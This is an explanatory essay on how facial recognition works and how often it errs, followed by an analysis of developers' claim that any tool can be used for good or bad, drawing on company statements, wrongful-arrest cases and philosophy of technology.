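# Facial recognition harms and the developers' defence that any tool can be used for good or bad

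## How facial recognition works and how it makes errors

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to recognise their owners, border agencies to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces to identify people in security camera images. Work on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at Panoramic Research in California marked points on photographs by hand and used a computer to compare 20 distances between those points. In 2014, researchers at Facebook trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on at least 800 photographs of each of 4,030 people. Accuracy rose sharply, and over the following decade most suppliers replaced their older methods with neural networks, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which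 advise the US government on science.

Since about 2016, critics have accused the people and companies that build or sell facial recognition software of marketing a product that misidentifies some groups more than others and is easily used for surveillance and harassment. Many of these developers have answered that people can use any tool for good or bad and that the user is responsible. The strength of that defence depends partly on what errors the software makes, how often it makes them, and whether they result from the developer's choices or the user's.

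### From a photograph to a score

A detector first finds the face in an image, then straightens and crops it. The software shrinks the crop to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is far less detail than a phone camera captures. Skin pores and individual hairs disappear at that size, and the small scars and moles that a human examiner would use to rule somebody out often disappear too.

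A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template. The developer has trained this network on a large collection of labelled photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The National Academies note that developers rarely train on images from the place where a customer will use the product, so the faces in training may differ from those the system processes in use.

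The next step measures how close two templates lie. If each list is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, one common measure is the angle θ between the arrows *a* and *b*:

similarity = cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value approaches 1 as the arrows come to point the same way. Other products measure the straight-line distance between the arrow tips, and most developers keep their exact method secret. Every method produces a single number, the similarity score. No two photographs of a face are identical, so a recognition system cannot require an exact copy, as password software can. Instead, it reports a match if the score reaches a cut-off called the threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

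Facial recognition algorithms score the similarity of two faces, and each developer has its own scale. Some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. A score of 0.95 therefore does not mean a 95% chance that the faces belong to one person. Grother compares the scores two algorithms gave to a pair of pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from the Japanese company NEC gave the pair 0.562, and a 2025 algorithm from the American company Paravision gave it 0.4118. The lower score was the stronger match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on Paravision's scale, while about one in 500 would reach the NEC score. Operators sometimes read scores as percentages anyway, and the National Academies warn that this can bias the person who checks the result.

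### Recognition and analysis

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored image, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many search compares a face with a whole database to find out who it might be. Police usually run such searches retrospectively, on existing photographs or footage. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the operator is looking for.

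Facial analysis is a different product that guesses a trait such as sex, age or mood from a face without identifying anyone. Grother writes that recognition concerns "who is in an image" and analysis concerns "what about an image".

Public debate often conflates facial recognition with facial analysis, and official usage is inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, found that companies sometimes sell analysis tools as facial recognition. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put detection, analysis and recognition under one heading. The National Academies, by contrast, left classification by race, gender or age out of their study. NIST tested both kinds of software in one programme until 2023, when it split the programme in two. Among bills before Congress, one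 on public housing would cover systems that infer emotion, while another covers only identifying and verifying people. The Congressional Research Service points out that a loose definition could accidentally restrict phone unlocking.

This confusion also leads people to misread the evidence. Software that labels a woman as a man has guessed a trait wrongly, but it has not mistaken her for another person. Such errors don't directly measure how often the same company's search product would return the wrong name. A good record at unlocking phones also doesn't carry over to searches of a large database, for arithmetical reasons explained below.

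### Two errors and one setting

A false match occurs when the software reports two different people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it reports two images of one person as different people. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in, and a false non-match makes the owner type a passcode. In a police search, a false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person, and a false non-match leaves a suspect unrecognised.

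False non-matches come mostly from ageing, injury and poor images, such as those with blur, shadow or a turned head. The most obvious cause of false matches is resemblance, and identical twins almost always produce them. In one test described by the National Academies, researchers placed a woman's photograph among 12 million others and searched with a picture of her sister. Every algorithm tested returned the woman as the closest face. Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows an example in which a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score against a stranger's. The rate of false matches also varies between demographic groups, often widely.

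Raising the threshold means that fewer strangers score high enough to match, but the software also misses more true pairs. At the extreme, as NIST (2019) explains, false matches approach zero and the software misses everybody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) gives figures for a product intended for British police. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and added about 180,000 police custody images to the database.

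| Threshold | People not in the database: searches giving a false match | People in the database: searches missing them |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5% | 0% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 0% | 0% |
| 7727 | 0% | 5% |

The middle row shows no errors in large part because the pictures were good. The volunteers knew they were being photographed, and the photographers retook custody-style and police-phone pictures that came out badly. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that scores vary with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold. With street-camera images, two pictures of the same person can score as low as pictures of two strangers, and then no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

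Small changes in the threshold can have large effects on the error rate. For one algorithm that NIST tested on white men, a threshold of 2.987 gave a false match in 30% of searches for people who were not in the database. Raising the threshold by about 12%, to 3.358, reduced that rate to 0.03%. A claim about a product's accuracy therefore means little unless it states the threshold. The developer determines how well the scores separate one person from another, and the user chooses the threshold, so both contribute to the errors.

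### One face against a million

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police force searches one face against a database of N = 1,000,000 people, none of whom is the person in the picture. Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people reaches the threshold. Then:

expected false matches = N × FMR

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

| False match rate (invented) | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
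|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Apple says Face ID, its phone-unlocking system, has a false match rate of about one in a million. That rate is a strong safeguard on a phone, which makes one comparison at a time. At the same rate, a search of a million strangers would produce about one false match on average.

The formula is a simplification because it treats every comparison as independent and gives every pair of people the same chance of a false match, when that chance varies between real pairs. Grother notes that some search algorithms also keep their false match rate roughly steady as the database grows. With the others, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold, which causes more missed matches.

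### A crowd with few wanted faces

Live scanning adds another difficulty, because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. In another invented case, 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist and 20 who are pass a camera in a day. The system recognises 90% of those on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False alerts: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100
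- Share of alerts that are wrong: 100 / (100 + 18) = 85%

The developer could truthfully report that 99.9% of people not on the list walked by without an alert, and a critic that 85% of the alerts were wrong. Both figures describe the same day, but the first is a percentage of everyone not on the list and the second is a percentage of the alerts. Anyone comparing statistics on live systems needs to know which total each one uses.

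The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 2,000 of them had passed the camera, the same software at the same setting would have given 1,800 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 5% would have been wrong. The user's choice of location and watchlist can therefore matter as much as the algorithm. A stricter threshold would also lower the share of wrong alerts. If it cut false alerts to one in 10,000 people but caught only 80% of the wanted people, the original crowd would produce 10 false alerts and 16 correct ones. More than a third of the alerts would still be wrong, and the software would miss four wanted people instead of two.

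Grother gives a similar example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, each honest visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of triggering an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alerts. If a listed cheat came in once a week, staff would get about 35 false alerts for every real one.

### When the right person is not in the database

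Police investigators often use no threshold. According to the National Academies, the usual search in a criminal case returns a fixed number of candidates in order of similarity, and officers look through them for the person in the picture. If the suspect is not in the database, the software still returns a full list, with the stranger it scores as most similar at the top. Grother says the false alarm rate for this kind of search is 100% whenever the right person is missing.

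Searching without a strict threshold can turn up the right person even when the photograph is poor. In one NIST test with a badly blurred photograph and a database of 12 million, one algorithm ranked the right man 16th and another ranked him 42nd. A threshold strict enough to exclude strangers would probably have excluded him too. An investigator with no other lead may think a list of 50 names is worth having even if only one is useful.

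If a search returns 50 candidates and one is the suspect, the other 49 risk being misidentified. Officers must rule them out by eye, and people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when tired, untrained or short of time. A larger database makes this harder because the closest match among more strangers will tend to look more like the suspect. The system also returns a ranked list of candidates even when the suspect is not in the database.

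A threshold does not remove the risk of error if the user can lower the threshold. Grother describes how this can happen at Clearview AI, an American company that searches billions of face images from the web. When a search returns nothing, the operator may lower the threshold and receive two leads, even though the first search may have been empty because the person was not in the database.

According to the National Academies, false matches come mainly from searches for people who are not in the database. Headline accuracy figures often exclude these searches. The National Academies also report that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of 12 million mugshots, but those searches used good photographs of people who were in the database.

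### The dispute from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the Russian app FindFace let the public photograph strangers and search for their profiles on the social network VKontakte. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, reported that false match rates differed between demographic groups. In 2020 newspapers reported that police had arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after false matches. More than two dozen American municipalities banned government use of one-to-many search in the early 2020s. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after a system in its shops produced thousands of false matches. In 2026 plaintiffs were still asking courts to decide who is responsible for the technology's harms.

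## What developers have said in defence of the technology

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and about three dozen other groups asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its image recognition service, to police forces. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had loaded 300,000 booking photographs into the service and was paying $6 to $12 a month to search them. Amazon replied that "our quality of life would be much worse today" if society had outlawed every technology that someone might abuse, and said it required its customers to obey the law (Gray, 2018, *Critics Ask Amazon to Stop Selling Facial Recognition Technology to Police*). Developers in several countries have since made similar arguments.

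### Computers, books, knives and guns

Amazon's executives made the same argument with a different comparison. In June 2018 Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), published a post called *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. He wrote that the world would be "a very different place" if fear of misuse had stopped people buying computers.

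At the Wired25 conference in San Francisco on 15 October 2018, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that people had created fascist empires with books, but "it doesn't mean the book is bad", and that society slowly develops an "immune response" to bad uses. According to Business Insider India's *Jeff Bezos* (2018), he was talking about social media and new technology in general, so his remark applies to Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, only by extension. He also said he worried that autocratic regimes would find some of these technologies very useful. Vanian (2018), in *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets*, reported that Bezos defended Amazon's military contracts at the same event, some months after employees had asked him to stop selling facial recognition to police.

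In June 2019, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, likened artificial intelligence to a steel mill, whose steel may go into incubators for babies or into guns. When the BBC asked him about the ethics of Rekognition, he replied, "That's not my decision to make" (*Amazon's next big thing may redefine big*). The same month, Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, told the Code Conference in Arizona that "you could use a knife in a surreptitious way" and that some things depend on trusting people to act responsibly, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy*.

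In a reply on 12 June 2020 to questions from a committee of the US House of Representatives, Clearview AI's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, called facial identification "neutral but capable of being used for good or evil" (Ekeland, 2020). He compared Clearview to Google, and regulating its results to a government telling people which library books they may borrow. In September 2026, the company was disputing the British data protection regulator's view that its product amounts to monitoring, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*.

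PimEyes is a website where anyone can pay to search the web for a face. Giorgi Gobronidze, who had bought the site, compared it to a gun in a 2022 interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, headed *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*. He said that the person who fires the gun is to blame for a shooting, not the gunmaker. He added that PimEyes had a duty to keep the risks low.

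Other developers compared facial recognition to earlier inventions. Artem Kukharenko, co-founder of NtechLab, the Russian company behind FindFace, said in 2020 that people are "always a little bit concerned about every new invention" and gave mobile phones and social networks as examples (Biometric Update, *Focus face biometrics work on solving real-world problems, NtechLab Co-founder urges*). Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, gave the US Senate a longer list in November 2023, naming the printing press, the Kodak camera, the typewriter and the car (Ton-That, 2023, *AI Insight Forum*).

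In 2019 a reporter asked Yin Qi, chief executive of the Chinese developer Megvii, about Xinjiang, where the Chinese government was using surveillance against Muslim minorities. Yin answered that "technology is definitely not to blame, definitely someone should be responsible", without saying who, according to the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. Xu Li, chief executive of SenseTime, another Chinese developer, responded to San Francisco's ban on police use in May 2019 by saying that governments should "craft regulations, instead of restricting use", according to The Star's *Cities should regulate facial recognition instead of banning it, China's SenseTime says* (2019).

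These comparisons support different policies. Hardly any democracy licenses books, but most restrict guns and license drivers, so a developer that compares its product to a gun or a car has not given a reason to leave it unregulated. AWS, Clearview and PimEyes also keep control that a steel mill or a knife maker loses when it sells its goods, because they run searches as an online service and can cut off a customer at any time. All three mention this power in their own defence.

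### Six claims

The statements contain at least six separate claims, and few developers make all of them.

| Claim | Stated outright by | Implied by |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is neutral | Clearview | Amazon, Megvii, PimEyes |
| Benefits outweigh harms | Amazon | Clearview, NtechLab, PimEyes |
| Users are responsible | Amazon, PimEyes | Clearview, Megvii |
| Terms of use forbid abuse | Amazon, Clearview | PimEyes |
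| No misuse has come to light | Amazon, Clearview, PimEyes | |
| Lawmakers should decide | Amazon, Clearview, SenseTime | |

The claim that the tool is neutral is philosophical, so no count of arrests or complaints could settle it. Developers have also made factual claims about benefits, terms of use and misuse, and a developer who relies on these accepts that the evidence could weaken the defence. If neutrality had been a sufficient defence, Jassy, for example, would have had no reason to say that police had not misused Rekognition.

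Dan Grimm, who ran the facial recognition product SAFR at the American company RealNetworks, wrote in an undated post that "like most technology, facial recognition can be used for good or evil". But he also said that companies' choices will do much to determine how the technology changes daily life, and called this a serious responsibility.

### The benefits

Wood wrote that "the benefits have far outweighed the risks", though he was speaking of thousands of technologies, not only Rekognition. His examples included preventing human trafficking and reuniting missing children with their families. Jassy later said the technology had helped reunite hundreds of children with their parents and save hundreds of trafficking victims. Ton-That told the Senate that a US task force using Clearview had identified 311 missing and exploited children in three weeks. He also described a Florida man who faced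 15 years in prison over a fatal car crash. The man's public defender used Clearview to find a witness, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Gobronidze said PimEyes had helped remove more than 10,000 images from other websites, 90% of them revenge porn.

These benefits are substantial if the figures are right, but the figures come from the companies selling the product, and none of those companies gave a figure for harms. The examples also cover only some of the disputed uses. A charity can search advertisements for missing teenagers without police scanning a street, and a developer could supply the charity and refuse the police. James Jacoby, a correspondent for the American documentary series Frontline, raised this distinction with Jassy in the interview *Andy Jassy* on 20 September 2019. Jacoby said he understood the case for using the technology to find missing children and asked why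 police should be allowed to experiment with it. Jassy replied that organisations responsible for public safety must have "the most sophisticated, modern technology", and that the law already governs what evidence police need for an arrest.

### Responsible users and the rules that bind them

Jassy also gave Jacoby the clearest version of the claim about users: "the people that use the technology have to be responsible for it". AWS supported this with an acceptable use policy that forbids illegal or harmful activity, including violations of constitutional rights. Jassy said that a customer who broke the rules would lose access to all of AWS, which for many organisations would mean losing much of their computing.

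AWS also advised police to use only results with a confidence level of at least 99%, and to treat them as one piece of evidence among several. Police could ignore this advice without breaking the terms of use. Jacoby said he had spent time with a police department that did ignore it and had the software return five possible faces for each search. Jassy answered that AWS has "conversations" with such customers and cuts off those it finds irresponsible. He also conceded that he did not think AWS knew how many police departments were using the technology, in which case it could not know how many followed its advice.

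Clearview's code of conduct made users responsible for everything done under their accounts and told them that search results were "indicative and not definitive". When the House committee asked how many users the company had suspended for breaking the code, Ekeland replied that this was confidential. The committee also asked whether Clearview had investigated after the *New York Times* reported in March 2020 that people outside law enforcement had been using the product. Ekeland said the company had not looked into individual cases, because it had already withdrawn access from all such users. Withdrawing access prevented further misuse by those people but did not establish what they had already done.

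Clearview's CEO, Ton-That, said in 2022 that the company had declined to delete images after the platforms they came from accused it of breaking their terms of service, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview CEO argues for facial recognition regulation and education in live interview*.

PimEyes had a stricter rule but weaker enforcement. Gobronidze said that ethical use meant searching only for oneself or for people who had consented, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on 'ethical use' of facial recognition search site*. When netzpolitik.org asked how the company would know whether a user had a friend's permission, he said, "We don't know this and we don't check it." He argued, reasonably, that checking would require PimEyes to collect far more personal data. Instead, the company looked for suspicious patterns, such as 1,200 searches in a day or one man uploading pictures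 of ten different women.

A user who searches for a few acquaintances would not stand out in that way. One PimEyes user said he used the site to find the real names of pornographic actresses and to look for explicit photographs of his Facebook friends, according to *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*, a report carried by the Star Tribune in May 2022. In September 2025, US Senator Blackburn wrote to Gobronidze about activists who had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 immigration officers (Blackburn, 2025). Two months earlier, Gobronidze had announced a tool for searching faces in billions of online videos, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces*.

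Developers also disagree about whether to judge customers before or after they do harm. Jassy said that AWS would sell to any foreign government that US law allowed and would act on "documented cases" of abuse. Grimm said that SAFR had begun to screen sales to governments in countries where it feared abuse, using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights. PimEyes blocked Iran, and Gobronidze said this was because the government might use the site to hunt dissidents. That decision fits poorly with his gun comparison, since he refused to supply a likely user because of what it might do.

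A developer's assurances can also stop being true when its customers change. Ton-That (2022), in *Response from Clearview AI to allegations that it enables surveillance*, said that the US Department of Homeland Security was not using Clearview for any immigration purpose "at this time". The OECD's *CBP Deploys Clearview AI Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy and Rights Concerns* (2026) reports that the department's border agency had deployed it by February 2026.

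In August 2019 Megvii pledged to guard against the weaponisation of its technology, and Yin described its commitments as "real policies, not mere words" in Biometric Update's *Megvii commits to guard against weaponization of facial recognition technology*. The company's share prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee. But Lagarrigue told the surveillance industry publication IPVM that he had declined the invitation and never joined, according to its report *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*.

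### "No reported misuse"

Wood wrote in June 2018 that "there has been no reported law enforcement abuse of Amazon Rekognition". Jassy repeated the claim at the Code Conference a year later and again to Jacoby, citing "zero reported misuses". Ekeland wrote in June 2020 that nobody had identified a "single concrete, actual harm" from Clearview, and Ton-That said in 2022 that he knew of no wrongful arrest resulting from it. Gobronidze said that "zero cases" of crime had involved PimEyes.

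The claim depends on reports of misuse reaching the company. Jassy said that complaining was easy and that AWS received complaints about its other services all the time. But a person whose face police have searched usually sees no sign of it, unlike someone who receives a fraudulent email and can see that something is wrong. Boghani (2020), in *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*, answered Jassy with the case of a man who faced drug charges in Florida in 2016. The arrest report did not mention facial recognition, and he learned that police had used it to identify him only when he questioned the detectives under oath. The case shows how a suspect could go through most of a prosecution without learning that there was a search to complain about, though it does not show that anyone misused Rekognition.

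Even a suspect who learns that police used facial recognition must still find out which company supplied the software, recognise that the police broke the company's rules, and produce the documented proof that, according to Jassy, AWS required. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told Frontline that Amazon was leaving ordinary people to discover whether somebody was secretly monitoring them.

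An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose police misuse a product 100 times, and each misuse independently has a chance *r* of leading to a complaint that reaches the developer. Then:

chance of no complaints = (1 − r)^100

If *r* is 10%, the chance of hearing nothing is about 0.003%, so silence would be excellent evidence that the misuse had not happened. If *r* is 1%, the chance is 37%, and silence would be weak evidence. Nobody has measured *r* for police searches, but the secrecy of the Florida search suggests that it is low.

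Jassy's better argument was that the press would find out about any abuse. People who believe that police have wrongly accused them do not keep quiet, he said, and "if you see police departments abusing facial recognition technology, that will come out". He was partly right, since newspapers began to report wrongful arrests in 2020. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented cases in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. These cases show that a lack of reports in 2018 or 2019 was weak evidence about what would emerge later, although they do not refute Amazon's claim about its own product because the count covers the whole industry.

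The word "misuse" also leaves out a lot. Jassy did not count the department that returned five faces per search as an example, and at the Code Conference he dismissed a press report on another police force as describing an experiment. An officer who follows every rule can still receive a false match, and the resulting arrest would be a harm but not a misuse. Ekeland's broader claim covered harm of any kind, but he supported it partly by saying that anyone can easily check a match "with the naked eye". The National Academies, however, found that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Ekeland also cited a company test in which Clearview correctly matched all 834 federal and state legislators it searched for. Politicians have many photographs online, so the test did not examine searches for people missing from the database, which produce most false matches.

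Gobronidze's figure has a similar weakness. He explained it by saying PimEyes would give information to the police if they asked, which suggests he was counting police requests. In the same interview, he said the company had recently banned 25 users of its most expensive plan, which had about 150 subscribers, for suspicious activity. Some of those 25 may only have been sharing an account, but PimEyes had clearly seen conduct it wanted to stop.

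### Leaving the decision to lawmakers

Vogels told the BBC that society should decide where the technology is acceptable. Jassy wanted the federal government to "hurry up", partly because he feared 50 different laws in 50 states. In September 2019 Bezos called facial recognition "a perfect example of where regulation is needed" and said that Amazon's staff were working on proposals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon announces facial recognition support after own technology faces privacy concerns* (2019). Clearview's position changed more. Ekeland argued in 2020 that any law on its search results must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, but by 2023 Ton-That was telling senators that the company welcomed regulation.

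Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, opened his post of 13 July 2018, *Facial recognition technology: The need for public regulation and corporate responsibility*, with the words "All tools can be used for good or ill." He wrote that even a broom can be used to sweep a floor or hit someone over the head. But he added that a more powerful tool can do more damage, and that facial recognition was powerful enough to threaten privacy and free expression. He called for legislation, asking Congress to set up an expert commission and to consider minimum standards of accuracy, human oversight of police use, notices in shops and legal rights for people whom a system misidentifies.

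Smith preferred law to self-restraint because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and because a competitor may make a sale that another company refuses. The second reason could be used to excuse selling to everyone, but Smith wrote that the need for government leadership "does not absolve technology companies" of their own duties, and said that Microsoft had already turned down some customers. According to Boghani, Microsoft disclosed in April 2019 that it had agreed to supply an American prison but had refused to put facial recognition in a police agency's cars and body cameras.

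Amazon and Microsoft therefore agreed that governments should regulate, but disagreed about what a developer should do in the meantime. A company that keeps selling while it waits for a law has made a decision, even if its chief technology officer says that the decision is not his. Smith had said of companies that sell to anyone that "the only principle you're following in practice is the pursuit of profit". When Jacoby read him this remark, Jassy replied that Microsoft's technology might be immature. Anima Anandkumar, formerly Amazon's principal scientist for artificial intelligence, thought that Amazon's was immature too. In early 2019 she and dozens of other researchers had called on Amazon to stop selling to police. She told Frontline that developers have a duty to act first because they usually understand a new technology better than lawmakers do. Amazon suspended police use in June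 2020, nine months after Jassy's interview.

### Developers who said no

Some people in the industry have gone further than asking for regulation and argued that nobody can stop the technology. *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible* (Read, 2020) quotes David Scalzo, an investor in Clearview, as saying that "you can't ban technology", even if the result is a "dystopian future". Gobronidze said that if PimEyes disappeared, copies would remain.

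In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then a Google executive, said that the company would not pursue mass facial recognition because he found the possibilities for misuse "very concerning", according to the Free Speech Project's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI defends use of its controversial technology*. Clearview later built such a tool. Google's refusal shows that a developer can decline to build a product it is able to build, and Clearview's willingness to build one does not settle whether either company acted well.

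The most direct dissent came from Brian Brackeen, chief executive of Kairos, an American company that sold facial recognition to businesses. Soon after the news that Amazon had police customers, he wrote in TechCrunch that his company opposed any use of commercial facial recognition by police or for government surveillance. He mentioned the saying that any tool can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but argued that there was "simply no way" police and surveillance agencies could use the software without harming citizens. He wrote that Kairos had therefore given up "very, very lucrative government contracts", and he accused competitors who accepted them of willfully endangering lives.

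Brackeen gave two reasons. The first was that developers had trained existing software on too few images of people of colour, so police might arrest or kill someone because of a false match. He said more varied training images would reduce that problem. He also objected to surveillance itself, pointing to China's camera networks and warning that governments would use the software to categorise, track and control people. Better accuracy would not address that objection, and might make such a system more effective. His evidence did not justify his certainty that police use must cause harm, but he was willing to lose money over his position.

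Axon, which makes body cameras for American police, decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition on them. On 2 December 2025 its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that it was evaluating the technology again. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the software had not been ready for responsible use in 2019 and that "a tool of this magnitude must meet a higher bar".

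## Whether a technology can be neutral

Comparisons with brooms, books and guns are fragments of an argument that developers seldom state in full. Written out, the dual-use defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can use facial recognition for good or for bad.
2. A tool that people can use either way is neither good nor bad in itself.
3. If a tool is neither good nor bad in itself, responsibility for any harm lies only with the person who used it badly.
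4. The harm that facial recognition causes comes from people using it badly.
5. Therefore the developer is not to blame for the harm.

Hardly anyone denies that facial recognition has some good uses, but critics dispute each of the other premises.

A developer's blamelessness does not mean that its product should stay legal or that it may sell to anyone, though developers and their supporters often draw both conclusions. If a manufacturer sold a paint before anyone could have known that it was poisonous, the manufacturer is not to blame, but the government should still ban the paint. A seller can also deserve blame when the product should stay legal, as when a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a man who has just threatened to stab his neighbour.

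A shopkeeper should refuse to sell a knife to a man who seems likely to hurt someone with it, even though a knife is an ordinary and useful object. Microsoft's Brad Smith compared facial recognition to a broom, which can be used to sweep the floor or to hit someone, but the company still turned away some customers over risks to human rights.

A developer that opposes a ban on facial recognition has to show that the ban would do more harm than it prevented. If a developer sells the technology to any buyer, it has to show either that it could not have foreseen or prevented what some buyers did with it, or that someone else is responsible for screening them.

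### The case for neutrality

Philosophers call the claim that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves the neutrality thesis. Most academics who write about technology reject it, according to *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller, 2021), but it remains common among developers and the public. Its most thorough defender is Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech.

Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, asks critics to point to the value in the blueprint of a road bridge. They will find numbers for the bridge's height and the roadbed's depth, and on site, bricks and pavement. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if objects contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify them by examining the objects. Since people cannot, he concludes that objects contain values trivially or not at all.

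Pitt adds that different people see different values in the same object. A football stadium may mean prestige to a university president and a professional career to a player, and Pitt asks which of them has put a value into the concrete. He grants that engineers make value judgements when they trade safety against cost. But he thinks it trivial to say that technology contains values in this sense, because people make such judgements in every kind of decision. He also worries, on moral grounds, that people who believe machines carry values will blame the machine for their own choices.

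A face-matching network fits Pitt's description well. It is a very large set of numbers, and nobody could tell from reading them whether its customer was a police force or a charity looking for missing children.

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, defend a weaker version of the thesis that technology is neutral. They imagine a terrorist pressing a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase holds an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nothing happens. The bomb affects whether pressing the button is wrong, so they reject the strong claim that objects never affect the morality of an action. They hold only that objects are not moral agents and bear no responsibility for their effects. Most critics of facial recognition could accept that, because they want to hold companies responsible, not software.

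### Bridges, benches and cameras

The best-known argument against neutrality comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner, a political theorist, wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses had deliberately made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. If Winner was right, the bridges enforced segregation whatever the drivers passing under them intended.

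Other scholars have since disputed the evidence about Moses. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, replies that the neutrality thesis is that objects *cannot* carry values, so even a hypothetical example would refute it. City benches with bars that stop homeless people from lying down are an example with less historical doubt.

Under Miller's test, an object embodies a value if it has a function that carries that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. A bench bar that also helped elderly people stand up would be a harder case. Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out how long objects last. The bridges stayed the same height after opinions about segregation changed, and some structures are nearly impossible to rebuild.

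By Miller's test, a general face-matching network does not clearly embody a bad value, because unlocking phones is an innocent reason for its design. An alarm that sounds when a camera detects a member of one ethnic minority probably does embody one, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason for building it. The test can establish that a product embodies a value, but a product that does not meet it may still not be neutral.

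Winner also distinguished values that belong to a whole type of technology from values that belong only to particular examples of it. For facial recognition, this distinction affects the choice between redesign and a ban. A developer can fix a police product if the problem is that it returns five faces however weak the matches are. But if the problem is that cameras can identify people at a distance without their knowledge, the developer of a live system cannot remove it without removing what the customer is paying for.

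Heyndels thinks Miller's test fails to answer Pitt and offers another reply. He argues that Pitt finds no values in a bridge because he describes it only as matter, whereas a bridge is something people made to do a job. Historians can discover what that job was, much as biologists discover the function of a wing. Heyndels extends this argument to functions that nobody intended. Miller had described a 2009 video in which an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels argues that such products, including facial technology that fails to recognise darker-skinned women, work against fairness even if their designers meant well. He adds that ignorance can itself be blameworthy, particularly when many people will use something new.

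Pitt could answer that the camera had a bad effect rather than a bad value. Whether HP is to blame hardly depends on which description is right, because either way HP could have tested the camera on more people before selling it.

Other philosophers have looked at how an object's design makes some actions easier than others. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller doubts this is true of everyone, since he carried a rifle for about three years of military service and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers make a version of the argument that does not depend on feelings. As Peterson and Spahn summarise it, a technology is morally relevant because it changes which actions are open to people and how attractive each action is.

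The face search site PimEyes, for example, accepts any photograph, so users can look up a stranger as easily as themselves, whatever the site's owner says about consent. The company chose not to check whose face a user uploads, and users had no part in that choice.

### From a neutral tool to a blameless seller

Even if Pitt is right that no object carries any value, that does not clear the developer of blame, because selling is something a person does. Pitt says that you cannot blame the machine, which leaves open whether you can blame the company that supplied it. Peterson and Spahn, who defend neutrality, describe technologies as passive and say that the active party is "the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell" them.

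An essay published by the IEET, a technology ethics institute, suggests that the idea of neutral technology appeals to people because humans have conceived, created and used almost every technology in history, so there was always somebody to praise or blame. But by that reasoning, the people who conceive and create a technology can be praised or blamed as well as those who use it.

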